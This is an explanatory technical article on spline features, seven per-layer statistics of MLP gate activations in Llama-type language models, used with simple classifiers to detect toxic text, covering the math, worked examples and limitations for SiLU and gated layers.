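# Spline features of language model MLP layers for detecting toxic text

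## What are spline features of a language model, and where does the idea come from?

Spline features are a short numerical summary of how a language model processes a piece of text. Each layer of the model contains thousands of units that open or close depending on the input. The features record the share of units that opened and how close any unit came to switching, using seven numbers per layer regardless of the text's length. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar introduced them in December 2023 in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Solves Toxicity Detection and Generation*, and used them as inputs to simple classifiers that label a text as toxic or identify the kind of source it came from. The name comes from splines, which are functions made of simple pieces joined at their edges, because one common kind of network layer is such a function.

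### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. It then updates these vectors in a stack of layers and uses the result to compute a probability for every possible next token. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 has 32 layers.

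Each layer has two blocks. The attention block lets the vector at each position take in information from earlier positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes, so earlier tokens affect the MLP's output at a position only through the information attention has already added there.

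Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the attention output and $f_i^{l}$ the MLP output. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that comes before each block.) Researchers call this running total the residual stream, following Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Most methods for reading information out of a model start from the residual stream itself. Spline features start from the MLP block, and specifically from which of its units a token switches on.

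### How two ReLU units divide a plane

An MLP block multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix to get one weighted sum for each unit, and some models add a constant. This sum is the unit's pre-activation. The block then applies a nonlinear function to each pre-activation and multiplies the resulting vector by a second matrix, which returns it to the size of the residual stream.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the simplest of the usual nonlinear functions. It computes max(0, u), which leaves a positive pre-activation u unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A ReLU unit therefore behaves as a gate. When the gate is open, the unit contributes a linear function of the input. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes closing the gate as having the same effect as setting that unit's row of the weight matrix to zero.

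Take an input with only two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an MLP with two gates. Let the first pre-activation be $x_1 - 1$ and the second $x_1 + x_2$. The first gate switches along the vertical line $x_1 = 1$, the second along the diagonal $x_1 + x_2 = 0$. The two lines cross and cut the plane into four regions. Suppose that the second matrix then forms two outputs, the sum of the two gate values and their difference (first minus second). Within each region the whole block reduces to one fixed matrix $A$ and one fixed constant $b$:

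| Region | Open gates | $A$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 < 1$, $x_1 + x_2 < 0$ | none | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}$ |
| $x_1 > 1$, $x_1 + x_2 < 0$ | first | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$ |
| $x_1 < 1$, $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ | second | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}$ |
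| $x_1 > 1$, $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ | both | $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$ |

The point (2, 1) lies in the last region. Its pre-activations are 1 and 3, so the outputs are 4 and −2, and the matrix and constant in the last row give the same outputs.

Nothing changes in principle with thousands of coordinates and thousands of gates. Each gate then switches along a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line, and the hyperplanes together cut the input space into many-sided cells. Such a cell is an affine region: a set of inputs on which the layer acts as one matrix plus a constant. The general formula is

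$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} (A_\omega x + b_\omega)\,\mathbb{1}_{\{x \in \omega\}}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all regions, $\omega$ is one of them, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\{x \in \omega\}}$ equals 1 if $x$ lies in $\omega$ and 0 otherwise. Only the term for the region containing $x$ contributes to the sum.

In mathematics, a spline is a function that is a polynomial of some degree on each region of its domain, with conditions on how smoothly the pieces meet. *SplineCam* (2023) notes that for degree one, the only condition is that the pieces join without a jump. Such a function is called an affine spline. In one dimension, its graph is a series of connected straight line segments. The toy layer is also an affine spline. For example, on the line $x_1 = 1$, the third and fourth rows of the table both give the outputs $1 + x_2$ and $-1 - x_2$, so the pieces meet there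 without a jump.

All of this is exact for ReLU. However, the features were tested on Llama and Mistral models, whose gated MLPs use a smooth function instead of ReLU and multiply the result by a second linear function of the same input. It is unclear whether the formula still holds with these changes.

### The proposal

In every layer, each token falls into one region, identified by its sign pattern, the list of which gates are open and which are closed. For a whole text, these lists have one entry per gate, per token, per layer, which is far too many for a convenient description, so Balestriero and colleagues use a few summary statistics instead. In each layer, they compute the share of gates that each token opens and summarise those shares over the text in four numbers. They also compute each token's boundary distance, the distance from its vector to the nearest hyperplane at which some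 gate switches, and summarise those distances in three numbers. This gives 224 numbers per text for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 560 for the 70-billion version. A standard classifier, such as logistic regression, then learns from labelled examples which combinations of these numbers are associated with toxic text. The language model itself is not trained further.

Their stated motive was that very little was known about how to extract a few informative features from a language model for a later task. The seven numbers are computed the same way at every layer and involve no learned direction, so the user does not have to work out beforehand which layer holds the relevant information or which direction in the residual stream encodes it. Instead, the classifier learns which features are useful from a few hundred inputs.

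Keeping only the share of open gates loses a lot of detail. In the toy layer, a token that opens only the first gate and a token that opens only the second both have half their gates open, so the share is the same for both, although the layer applies quite different matrices to them. The paper describes the reduction as very aggressive and best suited to coarse tasks, such as detecting toxicity and identifying a text's domain. The theory explains what the numbers measure but gives no reason why toxic text in particular should open more or fewer gates than other text, so the case for that is purely empirical.

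### Where the idea comes from

The theory predates its application to language models. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*, showed that a large class of deep networks can be written as a chain of spline operators, so that for any given input the output is a simple affine function of that input. The longer version, *Mad Max* (2018), observes that a network treats two signals as similar if they fall into the same region, and uses this to define a distance between signals based on their region codes. Spline features are related to this distance but cruder, since they keep only a few averages of the code.

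Black and colleagues brought the same geometry to interpretability research, which studies what a network has learned by examining its internal workings. They called a region's list of open and closed gates its "spline code", and reported that in their experiments on image classifiers and language models, region boundaries were denser where meaning changes. This is the closest thing to a reason for measuring boundary distance in the earlier literature. They also warned that regions are much harder to reason about than directions and would need to give better predictions to be worth using.

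The toxicity paper followed in December 2023. Its peer-reviewed version appeared in 2024 in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, under a more modest title, *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*. The conference's poster page still has the older title, with "Solves" instead of "Helps Solve", and an older abstract which states that the results "do not rely on approximations". The abstract in the proceedings omits that statement and describes the features as sufficient "to help solve" toxicity detection. The paper also reports a weakness in the safety training of language models, a separate finding from the detector.

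Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) say in their survey, *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, that their analysis does not fully cover transformers, though it does cover networks that are key building blocks of them. The same limit applies to spline features, since the theory covers the MLP block but not attention. The framework is still in use, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reviews it as groundwork for a study of unusually large values inside networks.

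### Region counts and reasoning

The toxicity paper also argues that the number of MLP regions within reach of the attention block's output can grow exponentially with that output's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which it can vary. The paper presents this as an upper bound, and the arithmetic behind it is standard. For example, fifty hyperplanes in general position cut a line into 51 pieces, a plane into 1,276 and three-dimensional space into 20,876. The bound applies to the number of regions that could be available, not the number a given text uses, and none of the seven features depends on it.

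Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024) extended the claim in *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in July 2024. They first trained a miniature one-layer transformer to reproduce a sine curve, and found that more attention heads (parallel copies of the attention computation) and a longer context both increased the number of regions and improved the fit. They then tested models of the Llama 3 family on school mathematics questions, placing between zero and ten examples before each question. They estimated intrinsic dimension by counting the earlier tokens that received an attention weight above 0.1. When that count rose in the final layer, the models answered more questions correctly, but a rise in the first layer had no reliable link with correct answers.

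This is a correlation involving attention weights. Cosentino and Shekkizhar counted regions only in the miniature model, and they inferred from the theorem that the larger models reason better because they reach more regions. The paper does not test the seven spline features, so it supports the toxicity detector only through their shared theory.

### Toxicity detection and how to score it

Toxicity detection is the task of deciding whether a text is abusive. Operators of websites and chatbots use detectors to block such text or send it to a human moderator. What counts as abusive depends on the people who label the examples. The best-known data set, from the 2017 Jigsaw challenge, consists of Wikipedia comments that human raters labeled for six categories: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate.

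A detector usually gives each text a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. A lower threshold catches more toxic texts but also flags more harmless ones. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the share of toxic texts caught against the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. This plot is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under it, the ROC-AUC, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one.

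Suppose a threat gets a score of 0.9, a veiled insult 0.4, an angry but clean complaint 0.6 and a request for a recipe 0.1. There are four ways to pair a toxic text with a harmless one. The threat outscores both harmless texts, and the insult outscores the recipe request but not the complaint. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the ROC-AUC is 75%. Random guessing would give 50% on average, and perfect ordering gives 100%.

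The area under the ROC curve doesn't account for how rare toxic text is in practice. For example, a detector might screen 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are toxic, and catch 90 of the toxic ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. An ROC curve of the usual bowed shape through that point has an area of at least 94% under it, which looks excellent. But the detector also raises 999 false alarms, so only about one in twelve flagged prompts is toxic. *Toxicity Detection for Free* reports that state-of-the-art detectors catch a small share of toxic texts when their thresholds are strict enough to keep false alarms rare.

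## How are the seven numbers per layer computed?

Balestriero and colleagues give the whole computation in thirteen short lines of Python. The lines go inside the code for Llama's MLP block in Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library. They run once per layer for each text and produce the seven numbers without changing anything else the model does.

### From token vectors to gate values

A Llama MLP block has three weight matrices, and PyTorch's *FeedForward* documentation page describes what each does in this type of block. `gate_proj` and `up_proj` each map the input vector to a longer one. The block applies SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, to the output of `gate_proj`, multiplies the result entry by entry by the output of `up_proj`, and maps the product back to the original size with `down_proj`.

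The listing reads only `gate_proj`. Its opening line, `h = self.gate_proj(x)`, computes one pre-activation for every token $t$ and every gate $k$:

$$h_{t,k} = w_k \cdot x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the token's vector as it enters the MLP block and $w_k$ is row $k$ of the `gate_proj` matrix. The rest of the listing summarizes this table of numbers. The features therefore contain no information from `up_proj`, which sets the sign and strength of an open gate's contribution to the output, so two tokens that open the same gates can still receive quite different updates.

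The default settings in Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation, which give a model similar to the 7-billion-parameter version, are 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 coordinates and 11,008 gates per layer, with no constants added to the weighted sums. Balestriero and colleagues cut every text off at 1,024 tokens to save computing power, so later tokens have no effect on the features. A text of that length has about 11.3 million pre-activations per layer, or 361 million across all 32 layers. The listing reduces them to 7 × 32 = 224 numbers, or 7 × 80 = 560 for the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter version.

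### Features 1 to 4: the share of open gates

The line `local_signs = (h > 0).float().mean(2)` replaces each positive pre-activation with 1 and every other with 0, then averages over the gates. With $K$ gates in the layer, the result for token $t$ is its share of open gates:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{K}\,\#\{k : h_{t,k} > 0\}$$

Features 1 to 4 are the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of these shares over the tokens of the text.

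The minimum and maximum can pick up a short unusual passage that barely affects the mean. If 999 tokens each open 40% of the gates and one token opens 60%, the mean is 0.4002, but the maximum is 0.6. This could help detect a short insult in a long document, provided that the insult changes the share of open gates.

The paper's formulas average the signs of the gates, counting +1 for open and −1 for closed, whereas the code averages ones and zeros. As long as no pre-activation is exactly zero, the mean sign is $2s_t - 1$. To convert the code's values to the paper's, features 1 to 3 are therefore doubled and reduced by 1, and feature 4 is doubled. Both versions contain the same information, but anyone comparing values from two implementations has to know which convention each one follows.

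### Features 5 to 7: the boundary distance

Gate $k$ switches where its pre-activation is zero, which happens on the hyperplane $w_k \cdot x = 0$. To find how far a token is from that hyperplane, move it a distance $r$ in the direction $-w_k/\lVert w_k\rVert$, where $\lVert w_k\rVert$ is the length of the gate's row. The pre-activation becomes

$$w_k \cdot \left(x_t - r\,\frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert}\right) = h_{t,k} - r\,\lVert w_k\rVert$$

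If the gate is open, this reaches zero at $r = h_{t,k}/\lVert w_k\rVert$. If the gate is closed, the token has to move the other way, so the absolute value of $h_{t,k}$ takes the place of $h_{t,k}$. No other direction gives a shorter route, because a step of length 1 can change $w_k \cdot x$ by at most $\lVert w_k\rVert$. The boundary distance is the smallest of these values over all gates:

$$d_t = \min_k \frac{|h_{t,k}|}{\lVert w_k\rVert}$$

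In the code, `w_norm` holds the row lengths, and `local_closest = (h.abs() / w_norm).amin(2)` divides the absolute pre-activations by them and takes the minimum over gates. The division is needed because a gate with large weights has large pre-activations even close to its hyperplane. Feature 5 is the minimum of $d_t$ over the tokens, feature 6 is the mean and feature 7 is the standard deviation.

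This formula is a special case of one in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), which gives the distance from an input to the nearest region boundary of a whole ReLU network. The general formula has the same form, but its denominator is the length of each unit's gradient, which measures how fast the unit's pre-activation changes as the network's input changes. In a single layer, the gradient is the row $w_k$. Spline features treat every layer separately, so each distance is measured from the input of that layer's MLP block and doesn't directly measure how far the original text is from a region boundary.

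### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two-dimensional inputs and three gates, whose rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 4), with lengths 1, 1 and 5. A text has three tokens, with vectors (2, 1), (−1, 2) and (−2, −0.5).

For the token (−1, 2), the pre-activations are −1, 2 and 3 × (−1) + 4 × 2 = 5. Two of the three gates are open, so the share is 2/3. Dividing the absolute values by the row lengths gives distances of 1, 2 and 1, so the boundary distance is 1. The same steps for all three tokens give:

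| Token | Pre-activations | Share of open gates | Distance to each line | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, 10 | 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | −1, 2, 5 | 2/3 | 1, 2, 1 | 1 |
| (−2, −0.5) | −2, −0.5, −8 | 0 | 2, 0.5, 1.6 | 0.5 |

The third gate shows the effect of the division. Its pre-activation for the token (2, 1) is 10, five times the first gate's, but the two gates' lines are equally far from the token.

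The seven features summarise the third and fifth columns:

| Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean of 1, 2/3, 0 | 0.556 |
| 2 | minimum of 1, 2/3, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | maximum of 1, 2/3, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | standard deviation of 1, 2/3, 0 | 0.509 |
| 5 | minimum of 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | mean of 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.833 |
| 7 | standard deviation of 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.289 |

The standard deviations use PyTorch's default, which divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens would give 0.416 and 0.236. The default leaves features 4 and 7 undefined for a single-token text. With the paper's sign convention, features 1 to 4 would be 0.111, −1, 1 and 1.018.

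### Which gates are open

The three lines in the example all pass through the origin and cut the plane into six regions, but the share of open gates takes only four values across them. For example, (−1, 2) opens the second and third gates and (2, −1) opens the first and third. The share is 2/3 for both, so features 1 to 4 don't distinguish them.

The boundary distance doesn't reliably fill this gap. It separates these two tokens, since (2, −1) is 0.4 from the line of the third gate. But (3, −1) lies in the same region as (2, −1) and has a boundary distance of 1, so replacing (−1, 2) with (3, −1) in the example would leave all seven features unchanged.

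Only the full sign pattern identifies the region. A layer with 11,008 gates could have up to $2^{11008}$ sign patterns before geometry rules some out, while the share of open gates can take only 11,009 values. Black and colleagues point out that the sign pattern also labels the path an input takes through the layers the pattern covers. *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns* (2025) extends the pattern to a whole ReLU network by stacking the on-off vectors of all the hidden layers into one vector.

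Balestriero and colleagues note that each token will almost surely fall into a different region from the others. A classifier that used the full pattern directly, treating every region as its own category, would rarely see the same region twice, so it would have nothing to learn from. Averaging makes texts comparable, but there are other ways to do that. For example, one could record how often each gate opens over the text, which would keep the identity of the gates but require 11,008 numbers per layer. Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that their seven features are only a small subset of what the spline theory offers.

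Summarizing over tokens also removes their order, so shuffling the rows of the first table would not change the second. Word order still affects the second table indirectly, through the attention blocks.

### The effect of rescaling

Because the gates have no added constants, every hyperplane passes through the origin and every region is a cone. Multiplying a token's vector by a positive number therefore keeps it in the same region. In the example, doubling all three tokens leaves features 1 to 4 unchanged. The boundary distances double to 2, 2 and 1, so features 5 to 7 become 1, 1.667 and 0.577.

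This fails if a gate has a constant term. For example, a gate with pre-activation $x_1 - 1$ is closed for the token (0.8, 0) and open for (1.6, 0).

Rescaling matters in a real model because Llama normalises each vector just before the MLP block. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Balestriero and colleagues state that the cone shape makes most of their features invariant to normalisation, and add in their appendix that a token's region is the same with or without it. This is true of the division, which rescales the vector by a positive number, but not in general of the learned factors, because multiplying coordinates by different amounts can change the vector's direction and move it across a hyperplane.

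The listing avoids the problem because the MLP block receives the vector after normalisation. But computing the features later from stored residual-stream vectors requires applying the normalisation first, or even the shares of open gates may be wrong.

The boundary distance from $x_t$ to the hyperplane of gate $k$ equals $\lVert x_t\rVert\,|\cos\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $x_t$ and the gate's row. Normalisation gives all tokens in a layer similar lengths, apart from the effect of the learned factors, so features 5 to 7 mostly measure angles and contain little information about the vector's length in the residual stream.

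### How close is the nearest hyperplane?

With thousands of gates, some hyperplane is almost certain to pass very near any token. Hanin and Rolnick proved that in a randomly initialised ReLU network with n neurons, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by n. They then trained small networks on MNIST handwritten digits and measured the distance at 10,000 random points. It stayed between roughly 0.4/n and 1.5/n throughout training. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) restates the result with an upper bound of the same form.

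These constants don't carry over to Llama, whose vectors have a different scale, but a rough calculation gives a sense of the distances. Ignoring the learned factors, a normalised vector with 4,096 coordinates has length 64. If the gate rows pointed in random directions, the vector's distance to each hyperplane would behave like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, with an average of about 0.8. The chance that a given hyperplane lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ would then be about $0.8\,\varepsilon$. With 11,008 gates, the nearest hyperplane would typically be about 0.0001 away, some 7,000 times closer than the average one.

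Trained gates are not random, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, the calculation suggests that features 5 to 7 depend on how many gates have pre-activations near zero, and that the thousands of gates that are firmly open or closed have no influence on them.

The smallest distance for a single token is also sensitive to rounding. Models often run in 16-bit arithmetic, and by the same estimate, rounding the vector to 16 bits shifts its distance to each hyperplane by around 0.0002, which is more than the distance to the nearest one. The mean over many tokens should be much more stable, because rounding changes which gate is nearest but hardly changes how many hyperplanes lie close to the vector. Feature 5 lacks this stability because it is the minimum over all gates and all tokens, not an average. In the paper's test of identifying a text's source, feature 5 was marginally less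 informative than the other features when the classifier used each of them alone.

### Filler tokens and text length

To process several texts at once, software usually adds filler tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length. A list called a mask marks the filler so that the attention blocks can ignore it. The MLP block doesn't need a mask, because it handles each position separately. The listing doesn't include one, so it computes its averages, minimums and maximums over every position, including any filler.

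Suppose the example text ends with a filler position whose vector is (0, 0). That position has no open gates and lies on every hyperplane, so its share and its distance are both 0. Feature 1 falls from 0.556 to 0.417, feature 5 from 0.5 to 0 and feature 6 from 0.833 to 0.625. In a real model, the filler vector may not be zero when it reaches the MLP block, but it would still count toward the features. The same text would then have different features depending on the length of the longest text in its batch.

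Hugging Face notes that the original Llama 2 has no usable filler token and that users have to add one themselves, so a careful user will notice the issue early. Running one text at a time avoids it, as does passing the mask to the listing and leaving the filler out. The paper does not state which of these remedies, if either, its experiments used.

Even when a text runs alone, Llama's tokenizer also puts a special beginning-of-sequence marker in front of it by default. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the marker's vector in each layer is the same for all texts. Its share of open gates is therefore a constant that enters every average. If the marker opened 90% of the gates in some layer and all other tokens opened 40%, feature 1 would be 0.45 for a text of ten tokens and 0.4005 for one of a thousand, counting the marker. If the marker always has the highest share in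 a layer, feature 3 is the same for every text and can't help the classifier distinguish them. The same is true of feature 2 if the marker always has the lowest share.

More generally, the features depend on the length of the text. A longer text has more chances to contain an extreme token, so its minimum tends to be lower and its maximum higher. A classifier could therefore use length indirectly if the toxic and harmless texts in its training set differ in length.

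### The classifiers

Balestriero and colleagues train three standard kinds of classifier on the features.

Logistic regression gives each feature $f_j$ a weight $\beta_j$, adds up the weighted features and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j f_j)}}$$

With 224 features, the classifier learns only 225 parameters. It can compare layers, for example by giving feature 1 a positive weight in layer 10 and a negative one in layer 9. But it can't learn that a text is more likely to be toxic when a feature is either unusually high or unusually low, because raising a feature always changes the probability in the same direction.

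A random forest can learn such a rule. It consists of many decision trees, each a sequence of tests such as whether feature 3 in layer 2 is above 0.55. Each tree trains on a random resample of the texts, and each test uses a feature from a random subset. The forest averages the trees' predictions. Gradient-boosted trees use the same kind of tests, but each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

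The classifiers also differ in how they handle the scale of the features. A tree only compares each feature with a threshold, so it doesn't matter whether the input is a share of open gates or a mean sign. Logistic regression is more sensitive to scale because Balestriero and colleagues use the default settings of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, which penalize large weights. If boundary distances really are around 0.0001 while the shares lie between 0 and 1, a distance feature needs a very large weight to have any noticeable effect, and the penalty prevents that. When reproducing the method with logistic regression, it would help to rescale every feature to a similar spread first.

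To identify the source of a text, the paper compares logistic regression with a random forest, training both on 70% of the data and testing on the other 30%, without tuning their settings. For the Jigsaw challenge, it uses gradient-boosted trees. For its mixed toxicity test, it applies logistic regression to all 224 features and a random forest to only the 21 features from the first three layers.

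Some experiments hide most of the training labels to see how few the method needs. They use self-training, in which the classifier trains on the labelled texts, labels the unlabelled texts it is most confident about, and then trains again on the enlarged set.

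## Do GELU and SwiGLU layers really have affine regions?

Strictly speaking, GELU and SwiGLU layers have no affine regions, meaning regions of input space where the layer acts as one fixed matrix plus a constant. The hyperplanes where gates change sign still exist, so the seven spline features remain well defined, but a token's sign pattern no longer determines which matrix the layer applies to it.

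*Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* makes the stronger claim that the region formula for ReLU layers is "an exact formulation of the MLP as used in LLMs". The MLP blocks of current models process a sequence of tokens instead of a single vector, use a smooth activation function, and include a normalisation step and a skip connection (which adds the input back to the output). Balestriero and colleagues argue that none of these differences matters.

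The argument about sequences is correct, because the block applies the same weights to each token separately. The arguments about smoothness and normalisation hold only in part. They also omit the fact that the MLP blocks of Llama and Mistral multiply the activated gate values by a second linear function of the input, which would make the layer quadratic even if its gates were ReLUs.

### How far SiLU and GELU are from ReLU

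SiLU, the activation function in Llama, and GELU, a common alternative, are

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(u) = u\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(u), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(u) = u\cdot\Phi(u)$$

where $\mathrm{sigmoid}(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $u$. Each function multiplies the pre-activation by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. ReLU uses a factor that jumps from 0 to 1 at $u = 0$.

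| $u$ | ReLU | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.142 | −0.004 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.269 | −0.159 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.858 | 2.996 |

The gap between SiLU and ReLU at input $u$ is $|u|/(1+e^{|u|})$. It is largest at $|u| \approx 1.28$, where it is about 0.28. For GELU the gap is $|u|\,\Phi(-|u|)$, with a maximum of about 0.17 at $|u| \approx 0.75$. GELU also approaches ReLU faster, with its gap dropping below 0.01 once $|u|$ exceeds about 2.7, compared with about 6.5 for SiLU.

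A small gap doesn't make the function piecewise linear. SiLU's slope is 0.5 at $u = 0$ and changes continuously on both sides. Its second derivative is zero only at two points, $u \approx \pm 2.4$, so SiLU isn't a straight line on any interval. The same holds for GELU, whose second derivative is zero only at $\pm\sqrt{2}$. A layer made of such units therefore has no affine regions, except in special cases where the curvature of different gates cancels exactly. At a hyperplane, the factor passes smoothly through one half.

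### The probabilistic reading

The claim of exactness rests on Balestriero and Baraniuk's *From Hard to Soft* (2018). Their original spline theory covers layers that apply a linear step followed by a convex, piecewise affine function. SiLU is neither, so they extended the theory by treating the choice of region as a statistical inference problem.

A ReLU unit chooses between two affine functions, 0 and $u$, and outputs the larger. Balestriero and Baraniuk imagine that the input vector came from one of two clusters, one centred on the origin and the other on the gate's weight vector, with the same random noise around each. ReLU corresponds to picking the more probable cluster and using its function. They point out that this hard choice throws away how confident the pick is, which depends on how far the input is from the boundary. The soft version keeps the probabilities. With suitable prior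 odds, the probability of the "open" cluster is

$$\frac{e^{u}}{e^{0}+e^{u}} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(u)$$

and averaging the two functions with these probabilities gives $(1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(u))\cdot 0 + \mathrm{sigmoid}(u)\cdot u$, which is SiLU. The probabilities belong to the interpretation and not to the network, which draws no random numbers. The same input always gives the same output.

A single parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1 connects the two versions. Let $t$ be the weight on the open function, and choose the $t$ that maximises

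$$\beta\, t u + (1-\beta)\,H(t)$$

where $H(t) = -t\log t - (1-t)\log(1-t)$ is the entropy, which is largest at $t = 1/2$. The first term favours putting all the weight on the larger function, and the second favours spreading it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$t = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\eta u), \qquad \eta = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

so the output is $u\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\eta u)$, a function known as swish. At $\beta = 0$ the weight is always 1/2 and the output is the straight line $u/2$. At $\beta = 1/2$ the sharpness $\eta$ is 1 and the output is SiLU. As $\beta$ approaches 1 it becomes ReLU. The largest gap to ReLU is $0.28/\eta$, so at $\beta = 0.9$, where $\eta = 9$, it has shrunk to about 0.03.

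GELU fits the same scheme with a different penalty. If $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(t))$ replaces the entropy and both terms count equally, the best weight is $\Phi(u)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Balestriero and Baraniuk leave other penalties to future work, but the GELU case follows from a short calculation.

Spline theory explains the sense in which SiLU is a softened ReLU, but the region formula is not exact for SiLU.

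### An average over regions is not membership of one region

In the ReLU formula, an indicator picks out the one region that contains $x$. In the soft version a probability takes its place:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{\omega\in\Omega} (A_\omega x + b_\omega)\,P(\omega \mid x)$$

This is correct for an MLP with SiLU and no second projection, but every region now contributes at every point, with weights that depend on $x$.

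The two-gate layer from the first section shows the effect. Its pre-activations are $x_1 - 1$ and $x_1 + x_2$, and its outputs are the sum and the difference of the two gate values. The points (2, 1) and (3, 1) both lie in the region where both gates are open. With SiLU in place of ReLU, the averaged matrices and constants are:

| Point | Pre-activations | Open probabilities | Averaged matrix | Averaged constant |
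|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1, 3 | 0.731, 0.953 | $\begin{pmatrix}1.684&0.953\\-0.222&-0.953\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}-0.731\\-0.731\end{pmatrix}$ |
| (3, 1) | 2, 4 | 0.881, 0.982 | $\begin{pmatrix}1.863&0.982\\-0.101&-0.982\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}-0.881\\-0.881\end{pmatrix}$ |

The ReLU layer would use the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$ and the constant $\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$ at both points. The SiLU layer uses a different matrix at each point, even though the sign pattern is the same. At (2, 1) its outputs are 3.589 and −2.127, compared with 4 and −2 for ReLU. If the two gates are independent, the region containing (2, 1) has probability only 0.70, and the neighbouring region where just the second gate is open has probability 0.26.

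With thousands of gates, the region that contains the token has almost no weight. If a layer has 11,008 gates and each is independently on its current side with probability 0.9, the probability of the full sign pattern is $0.9^{11008}$, or about $10^{-504}$. The output can still be close to that of a ReLU layer, because the errors of the individual gates are small and partly cancel. But it would be misleading to say that the token's region determines the layer's matrix.

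The probabilistic reading gives the features a sensible meaning. Features 1 to 4 summarise the share of gates that are more likely open than closed. For features 5 to 7, the distance to a gate's hyperplane times the length of the gate's row is $|u|$. The gate is on its current side with probability $\mathrm{sigmoid}(|u|)$, so a small boundary distance means that at least one gate is about equally likely to be open or closed. The features leave out how open each gate is. A gate with a pre-activation of 0.01 counts as much towards the share as one with a pre-activation of 10, although their probabilities of being open are 0.502 and more than 0.9999.

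### Are real gates close to hard gates?

The accuracy of the ReLU approximation depends on how many pre-activations are near zero in a trained model. Llama fixes the sharpness $\eta$ at 1, but training can still make a gate sharper by rescaling weights. Because $\mathrm{SiLU}(\eta u)/\eta = u\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\eta u)$, making a gate's weights nine times larger and the weights applied to its output nine times smaller has the same effect as raising $\eta$ from 1 to 9.

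By a rough estimate, how closely a SwiGLU layer resembles a ReLU layer depends heavily on the size of its gate weights. If the rows of the gate matrix pointed in random directions, and the normalised token vector had length 64 as estimated in the previous section, then a gate's pre-activation would vary around zero with a standard deviation equal to the length of its row. When a pre-activation is positive but below about 3, SiLU outputs less than 95% of what ReLU would. With rows of length 1, about 99.7% of pre-activations would be within 3 of zero, and the layer would hardly resemble a ReLU layer. With rows of length 10, only about 24% would be within that range.

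The rows of a trained weight matrix don't point in random directions, so we can only tell whether the ReLU picture is a good approximation for Llama by measuring the share of pre-activations in each layer with an absolute value below 3. The feature code already computes every pre-activation, so this would take one more line.

### The second projection makes the layer quadratic

Smoothness is the smaller of the two problems. If it were the only one, the layer would approach an affine spline as its gates became sharper, but a gated MLP does not.

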